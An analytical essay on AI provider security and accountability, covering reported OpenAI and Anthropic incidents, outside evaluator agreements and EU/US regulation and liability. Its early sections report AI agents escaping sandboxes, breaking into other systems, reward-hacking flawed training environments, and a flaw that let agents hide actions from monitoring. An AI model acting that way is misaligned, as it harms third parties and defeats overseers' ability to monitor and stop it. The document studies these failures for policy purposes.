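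An incident on 20 September challenged that rule. An agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to a lawsuit that California filed in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports, citing the complaint, that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested this account. If it is right, OpenAI had fixed its detection but still took too long to stop the run, and a rule that depends on people responding to an alert should probably be backed by an automatic shutdown. OpenAI had said in August that it was working towards one for severe cases.

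OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It had teams of agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The episode lasted 11 days from escape to restart.

### What Anthropic changed before July, and what it missed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an earlier company-wide effort, which its security team began in early April, months before either company disclosed an attack by its models. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older controls couldn't handle.

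About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it returned to its old work. This was sensible, because a temporary transfer otherwise tends to end when a product manager needs the engineers back. Most teams had met the criteria and returned by early summer. By then the company had cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

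In April the company also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It had been producing them faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 flawed environments to test their effect. In simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's production models behaved much better. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training tasks can do serious harm, but it can't show that the April review removed enough of them. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

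The effort largely missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran for Anthropic. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. The earliest incident happened in April, the month the security effort began, and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

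Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August. It built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to verify the sandbox before every evaluation, state in each prompt what is off limits, and confirm that the task has a solution, a check that would also have helped OpenAI.

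Anthropic says in a later assessment that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that finding the most worrying behaviour in advance is still hard.

OpenAI and Anthropic both protected the products they sold more thoroughly than the work they did not regard as a product. In August, Anthropic disclosed another gap of this kind. Filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that reorganises around its product launches can easily leave out contractors, test partners and experiments, even though they use the same models with fewer restrictions.

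### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company's security effort began. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

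Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, which could leave everyone worse off. In August it made a related distinction between pacing decisions a company can take by itself and those that require governments and rivals to act together, and it called for a mechanism to make the second kind possible. Transformer headlined its analysis of the February change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The obvious criticism is that a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead will seldom apply, because leading developers are usually close together, and that it lapses under the competitive pressure it was meant to resist.

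Anthropic's argument is stronger for dangers shared by the whole world than for the security of customers. If a rival releases a dangerous model anyway, one company's restraint may not prevent a catastrophe. But if Anthropic delays an insecure version of its assistant, a hospital that uses the assistant is safer whatever a rival does, unless the hospital switches to the rival's product. A provider could therefore drop a unilateral promise to stop developing more capable models and still keep a firm promise not to ship a product that fails its security conditions.

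By August the two companies seemed to have swapped positions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI pausing, while Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic's post of 31 August makes the contrast look smaller, since the company had also stopped some training and testing. Neither company halted all development to wait for outsiders to agree that its safeguards were adequate, though that would have been closer to what people had expected the old pledge to mean.

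### How much have outsiders checked?

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, and they published 91 pages. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's staff had missed warnings in May, in June and on 5 July, before that period began, and the company discovered the attack after it ended. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did, but most of what is known about OpenAI's mistakes comes from OpenAI itself.

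On 22 October METR and Redwood reported on another review, a pilot from earlier in 2026. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

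California's attorney general gives a much harsher account in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He blames an internal culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and ...". He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, and that it admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but withheld the details. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

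The charge resembles the Review Board's verdict on Microsoft, but for now it deserves less weight. The Board reached its conclusion after an investigation in which Microsoft cooperated, whereas California is trying to win a case and complains that OpenAI gave it little more than public posts and redacted messages. Still, OpenAI's own account of missed warnings supports part of the charge, and nobody outside the company can settle the rest without the records.

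In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators may see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems where an assessment needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine the monitoring and alignment of the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

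The terms give less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but makes the same complaint. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

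That last condition matters most for questions about the organisation. An evaluator can test a monitor without needing permission to quote anyone. But evaluators learn from conversations that a manager overruled an engineer or that a team ignored an alarm. Apollo may at least state that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The assessments also focus on models and safeguards, so even a complete set of reports might not show whether people inside OpenAI feel able to stop a run.

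### Did anyone move before an incident?

| Case | Trigger | Whose authority | What the company gave up | Duration | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Worms in 2001 | The chairman | Work on Windows by 8,500 engineers | Ten weeks, then a permanent process | No official review |
| Microsoft, from 2023 | A foreign intrusion, then the Board's report | Senior executives, with pay attached | Work equal to 34,000 full-time engineers | Still running in 2025 | The Board examined the failure but not the repair |
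| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Its own view of rising risk | The security team | Most new features, 150 product engineers, a month of changes to training tasks | About two to three months for most teams | None of the results |
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack, then tests of Astra | Company leaders | Two weeks of training, a later start for the largest run, delays to Astra | Up to six weeks | METR and Redwood, for one week of events |
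| Anthropic, July to August 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure, then its own incidents | Company leaders | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Several weeks, longer for some training | A METR review, planned in August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Another escape | Company leaders | Training of its most capable models | At most 11 days | None reported |

Anthropic's spring effort is the clearest case of a company changing course before a known incident forced it to. It gave up new features for months because of what its security team expected, without a worm, a foreign intrusion or a government report to prompt it. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which published it a month after disclosing its own failures and had good reason to emphasise its foresight. But the reassignment of 150 engineers would be hard to fabricate, and the company also volunteered that the effort had missed the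 evaluations.

OpenAI's decision to delay Astra is a weaker example. Test results alone triggered it, which is how a release gate is supposed to work, but it came less than three weeks after the company had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Nobody can tell whether the same results would have delayed Astra in June, when staff let the evaluation continue despite an alarm.

These cases may make foresight look rarer than it is. A company that fixes its weaknesses in time has no breach to explain, so investigators don't write about it and few people hear what it gave up. The cases are more useful for showing what foresight is likely to miss. In April, Anthropic's staff worried mainly about attackers getting in and about what their own agents might do on company systems, and they spent months on both. Meanwhile, one of their models was getting into someone else's computers from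 a test environment that another company ran.

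## What would make providers accept the responsibility?

Most companies that reorganised around security did so after a failure embarrassed them in public. Waiting for a failure is a poor policy, but it is often more profitable than preventing one, because customers bear most of the losses from an insecure product.

Take an invented example. A flaw in an AI assistant will cost each of 10,000 customers $500, or $5 million in all, and the provider can fix it for $2 million. The fix is plainly worth making. But the provider's own losses, from refunds, support calls and cancelled contracts, come to only 10% of the total. The fix would save it $0.5 million, so it leaves the flaw alone. A fix that costs C and prevents losses of L pays for a provider that bears a share s of those losses only if

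sL > C

Here s has to exceed 2/5, so the provider fixes the flaw only if it bears more than 40% of the loss. If the fix cost $200,000, a share of 4% would be enough, so even this provider makes cheap fixes without persuasion. If the fix cost $6 million, even a 100% share would not be enough, which is the right result because the fix would cost more than it saved.

Customers could each pay an extra $200 to cover the fix, which would spare each of them $500. But they can't easily tell how secure a product is before they buy it, and every seller claims to be secure. A customer who thinks such a claim has a 30% chance of being true should pay at most $150 extra (0.3 × $500), which is less than the $200 an honest provider needs. A rival that makes the same claim but skips the work can charge less. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market, where buyers'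 doubts drive out sellers of good cars.

Governments and large customers have tried to change these numbers with voluntary promises, purchasing rules, regulation and liability.

### Voluntary promises

Nearly 70 companies had signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge when it launched in May 2024, according to ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program*. Signatories promised to work towards seven goals within a year: increase the use of multi-factor authentication, reduce default passwords, reduce whole classes of vulnerability, get more customers to install patches, publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, publish accurate CVE records, and make it easier for customers to find evidence of break-ins. The pledge covers business software and online services. None of its goals is specific to AI, although the supporters quoted in CISA's *Statements of Support for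 the Secure by Design Pledge* include Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, and the AI companies Scale AI and HiddenLayer.

By April 2025, the pledge had more than 250 signatories according to Cybersecurity Dive, or about 300 according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much companies changed. Claroty, a security company, wrote in its statement of support that it already met or exceeded most of the goals. By June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed reports from only ten companies. Other signatories may have reported elsewhere, but CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence", so there is no official count of how many kept their promises.

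The reports describe some real changes. Snowflake, which stores data for other companies, announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. But attackers had used stolen passwords in 2024 to take data from many of Snowflake's customers, so the company had strong reasons to do this even without a pledge.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wanted firmer commitments but weakened them after industry executives objected. Companies complained that the agency was regulating software by other means. Jack Cable, one of the programme's three senior advisers, left at the end of the Biden administration, and the other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced in April 2025 that they were leaving. CISA's acting director said that its approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. A voluntary programme depends heavily on officials who keep asking companies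 for results, so losing all three advisers in a few months probably hurt this one more than a similar loss would have hurt a law.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is more demanding. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Outside auditors would be better than a pledge that nobody checks, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor's findings would help a hospital choose an assistant only if the hospital could read them. The accord is too recent to have measurable results.

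A promise of this kind can speed up fixes that cost a provider little, and it gives security engineers something to quote when they argue with their managers, but it doesn't change who bears the $5 million.

### What buyers can demand

A large customer can make security a condition of sale. Suppose the provider in the example earns $3 million in profit from one buyer, who threatens to leave unless the provider fixes the flaw. If the provider thinks the buyer is more likely than not to follow through, its expected loss from leaving the flaw in place is more than $1.5 million. Added to the $0.5 million the provider would save anyway, that covers the fix. If the provider ships the fix to everyone, the other 9,999 customers benefit without having to negotiate.

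The US government tried to use its buying power in this way after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers reached federal agencies through a tampered software update. From September 2022, its policy was that agencies should have each software supplier sign a statement that it followed certain secure development practices. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*. The supplier assessed itself, and an agency could refuse the software if it didn't receive a satisfactory statement.

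Less than two years later, on 23 January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the policy. Its director, Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Lipner, who runs the industry body SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework.

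Both can be right, because the form would mainly have burdened suppliers without a mature programme, the ones it most needed to reach. "Unproven" is a fairer criticism, because a signed form shows only that the supplier was willing to sign it. Vought gave no figures on whether the software became safer or what the process cost.

Agencies may still use the old form and may require suppliers to provide a software bill of materials on request. For cloud platforms, Vought advises them to ask for a list of the components actually running. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for sellers, who may now face different demands from each agency. The government has also given up some bargaining power, since a supplier can more easily refuse one agency than all of them.

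Large buyers of AI products can ask providers for attack results at different numbers of attempts, advance notice of model changes, logs they can export and permission to run their own tests. CISA's *Building Secure Design Ecosystem* describes giving customers key questions to ask vendors, much as safety campaigns taught people what to ask about cars. A single hospital that asks will often get a standard brochure, but fifty hospitals that buy together have a better chance of getting useful answers, and they can share the cost of an expert who understands them. Without such groups, buyers' demands mainly protect customers who were already powerful, especially if the provider builds a safer version for them and leaves everyone else on the old one.

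### The European rules

Regulation can require providers to accept responsibility even when customers lack the bargaining power to demand it. The broadest law of this kind is the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), NCSC Ireland lists enforcing secure-by-design principles among its core objectives. The EU's AI Act adds duties for certain AI systems and models, and some US states have laws for the largest developers.

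| Law | Who it covers | What the provider must do or show | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | The same manufacturers | Assess risks, meet the security requirements and declare that the product conforms, with outside assessment for some products | The same authorities | 11 December 2027 |
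| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | Build systems that resist attacks, including poisoned data and manipulated inputs | Mainly national authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models against attack, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2025 |
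| California and New York laws | The largest AI developers | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | State authorities | January 2026 and January 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act fills one of the gaps in ETSI's AI standard by requiring products to ship with a secure default configuration. A maker and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. If this rule had applied to Ray when researchers reported its open control panel, telling customers in the documentation to block unauthorised access would have been a weak defence.

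The Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, whatever the maker's documentation promises. Like ETSI's rule on withstanding attacks, this would bar every product built on a language model if read literally. But the Act's requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, so a provider will presumably argue that limits around the model prevent attackers from exploiting the weakness to do serious harm. That would be good for customers, because the provider would need real limits to make the argument.

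The EU Cyber Resilience Act may cover some AI products but not others that pose much the same risk to customers. It covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, but standalone cloud services generally fall outside it, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*. A coding agent that customers install on their laptops seems to be covered, including the part that runs on the provider's servers, but a chatbot that people use only through a web browser may not be.

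### Reporting within a day

Until September 2026 most companies disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Now a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the fuller notification. The reports go through a single website to ENISA and the national response teams, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users. Unlike most of the Act's other requirements, this duty extends to products that were already on sale.

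The 24-hour deadline might not have prevented OpenAI's 29-day delay in the Medicare case, even if the victim had been in Europe. These rules cover flaws in a manufacturer's product and incidents that affect that product's security, whereas OpenAI's agent broke into somebody else's server during an internal training run. EchoLeak might not have required a report either, because only exploited vulnerabilities count and Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

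Providers that fail to report, or report late, can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, Mondaq notes. The same maximum applies to breaches of the security requirements. The provider in the example needs to expect another $1.5 million in penalties before the fix pays for itself. If the maximum fine is about $15 million, that means a 10% chance of paying it, which would be hard for national authorities to achieve with thousands of products to watch. For a provider with $20 billion in turnover, 2.5% is $500 million, and a 0.3% chance is enough. The fines should therefore influence the largest providers most, if authorities are willing to impose them. Authorities can also order a dangerous product off the market, which may frighten a smaller company more than a fine.

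Nobody yet knows how well any of this works. ENISA's reporting site was running by November 2026, but its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* gives no count of notifications. Many companies may not know they have to send any. In *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), Greenbone, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, cites a survey by the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act.

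### How the two European laws fit together

A high-risk AI system can also be a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. *Recital 77* of the EU AI Act explains that, to avoid duplicate work, a provider that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the cyber security part of the AI Act's Article 15. The provider has to demonstrate this in the product's EU declaration of conformity, and its risk assessment should include AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. This doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, the other subjects of Article 15, so the provider is still separately responsible for dangerous mistakes its model makes without any attacker.

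The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the main start date for the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. The duties for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules now start in August 2028. According to the Council of the EU, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. It would have been hard to ask a small medical software firm to comply when nobody had agreed how it could prove compliance. But the delay means the customers most exposed to harm wait longest for a legal right to secure products.

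ETSI's standard for AI security doesn't fill the gap by itself. It is a European Standard, but that doesn't make it law. Under EU rules, a company is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Following ETSI's standard doesn't appear to create that presumption under either Act. A provider can still use the standard to organise its work and to show an authority that it took security seriously, but the authority could decide that this wasn't enough.

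Article 55 already applies, but only to the few companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. It requires them to protect their models mainly against theft and tampering, so, like RAND's security levels, it does little for customers' own security.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has similar limits. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets severe harm from frontier models. Neither law was written for cases like an assistant exposing one hospital's records, though that would be a disaster for the hospital.

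### Who can sue, and for what?

Liability directly increases the provider's share of the loss by letting the victim recover it from the provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets new EU rules, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The rules apply to products placed on the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

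The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so it covers the browser chatbot that may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. AI providers count as manufacturers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the provider was careless. They don't need a contract with anyone, so the telephone patient whose appointment the hospital's assistant cancelled could bring a claim if the missed treatment made them ill.

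A patient would normally have no hope of proving a defect inside an AI system. Under the directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or malfunctioned in an obvious way. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

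Providers lose several familiar excuses. They can't use a contract to exclude liability to the injured person, or a warning to make a defective product safe, so they gain much less from passing a vague notice about prompt injection down the supply chain. They also can't reduce their liability by blaming the attacker who exploited the flaw, although a customer who negligently ignored a security update may recover less compensation.

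Providers still have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed it. It shouldn't help much with prompt injection, which is easy to discover, though hard to fix. A provider would do better to argue that its product wasn't defective, because the public can't reasonably expect a language model to resist every attack. Courts will have to decide what people are entitled to expect. They may well decide that people can expect an assistant not to cancel a patient's chemotherapy at an attacker's request, even if the attack is sophisticated.

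The directive's main weakness is that it covers only some losses. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so the hospital can't. The European Parliament and Council also excluded property used only for work, data used for professional purposes and purely financial loss.

| What the AI product did | Can the victim recover under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Cancelled a treatment, and the patient became seriously ill | Yes, if the defect caused the illness |
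| Deleted a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, for the resulting material loss, such as the cost of recovery |
| Deleted a freelancer's client files | No, because the data had a professional use |
| Leaked a patient's medical records | Not for the leak alone, though data protection law may help |
| Sent a customer's savings to a fraudster | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
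| Forced a hospital to pay staff to rebuild its calendar | No, because the hospital isn't a natural person |

Most of the attacks that customers of AI products worry about are in the lower half of that table. Suppose the directive covers a fifth of the $5 million loss in the example, and customers recover half of that. The provider pays another $0.5 million, and its share of the loss rises from 10% to 20%, still only half of what would make it fix the flaw. Few people sue over $500, although consumer groups can sometimes bring a case for many people at once. The effect could be much larger for a product that can injure people, because one serious injury may cost more than the fix.

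When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them, and that company can then pursue the others for their share. This helps the patient, but the hospital's small software supplier may have to pay alone, because the developer of the underlying model can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the supplier's design, for instance from giving the assistant too much access. That would be harsh if the supplier had no way of knowing how easily the model could be fooled, but fair if it ignored a clear warning.

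The directive is too new for anyone to know whether it changes what providers build. The Commission doesn't have to publish its first evaluation until December 2030.

### Small firms and free software

Complying with rules takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If risk assessments, records and legal advice cost $100,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm with $1 million in sales and 0.01% for a firm with $1 billion. Heavy rules can therefore protect large providers from competition, including from safer products. Volunteers who write free software have no revenue to cover these costs and might stop publishing it.

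European lawmakers have exempted free and open-source software from the liability directive when people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the defects. This seems right, since the company earns money from the product and can test the component. The exemption may not cover a large developer that gives away an open-weight model to promote its paid services, because giving the model away can still be a commercial activity.

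Under the Cyber Resilience Act, organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties than manufacturers. They do not have to report until 11 December 2027, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The Commission also published guidance in July 2026 with particular attention to small firms, but it is more than 80 pages long (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), which may be daunting for a firm with ten employees.

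The liability directive also helps small software makers. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's component into its product can agree in advance not to recover its costs from that firm, and the victim's rights stay the same. This protects small firms that supply large ones, but many AI start-ups instead build their products on a much larger company's model.

Rules should scale the paperwork to the size of the firm and the security requirements to the danger of the product. A tiny company's browser agent can empty a bank account as quickly as a large company's. Regulators could give the tiny company a short form, free test tools and more time to file its final report, while still requiring it to keep saved logins away from hostile web pages.

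### Slower releases and compliance on paper

If every change to a product triggers a new assessment, a provider may hold back a security fix to avoid the paperwork. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, raised this concern during the European Commission's consultation, and its *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomes revisions that reduce the risk for routine fixes. A retrained AI model is a harder case because it may fix one vulnerability and introduce another. A provider should be able to restrict an agent's access without waiting for an assessor, and then submit the new model to a full test.

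Providers also object that the presumptions in the liability directive could make them pay for harm they didn't cause. A patient's condition might have worsened even if the appointment had gone ahead, or the attacker may have used a stolen password rather than a flaw. Providers will sometimes pay for such harm, but they are usually the ones that can find out what caused it. If a provider's logs show that a hospital clerk cancelled the appointment, it can quickly rebut the presumption. If a law requires it to keep such logs and it didn't, the court presumes a defect. That gives providers a financial reason to keep the records that customers need after an attack. However, the directive protects legally privileged documents, so a provider that conducts its investigations through lawyers may still be able to withhold some of its best evidence from the victim.

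Vought's complaint about the federal form applies to every rule that relies on documents. A safe harbour is the usual proposal for rewarding good work without constant lawsuits. It protects a company from some legal consequences if the company can show that it followed recognised practices. The Biden administration proposed one in its 2023 cyber security strategy, alongside a plan to make software makers liable for insecure products, and suggested NIST's framework as a starting point. Congress has not passed such a law.

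A safe harbour gives companies certainty and could persuade a cautious one to invest in good practices. But if it removed all liability, the provider in the example would go back to bearing 10% of the loss once it had completed the paperwork, and would have no reason to spend the $2 million. A narrower version would protect a provider that had followed good practice from fines and punitive damages, but still require it to compensate the people its product harmed. This protection should also lapse if the provider's own field data showed that customers kept getting hurt and the provider changed nothing.
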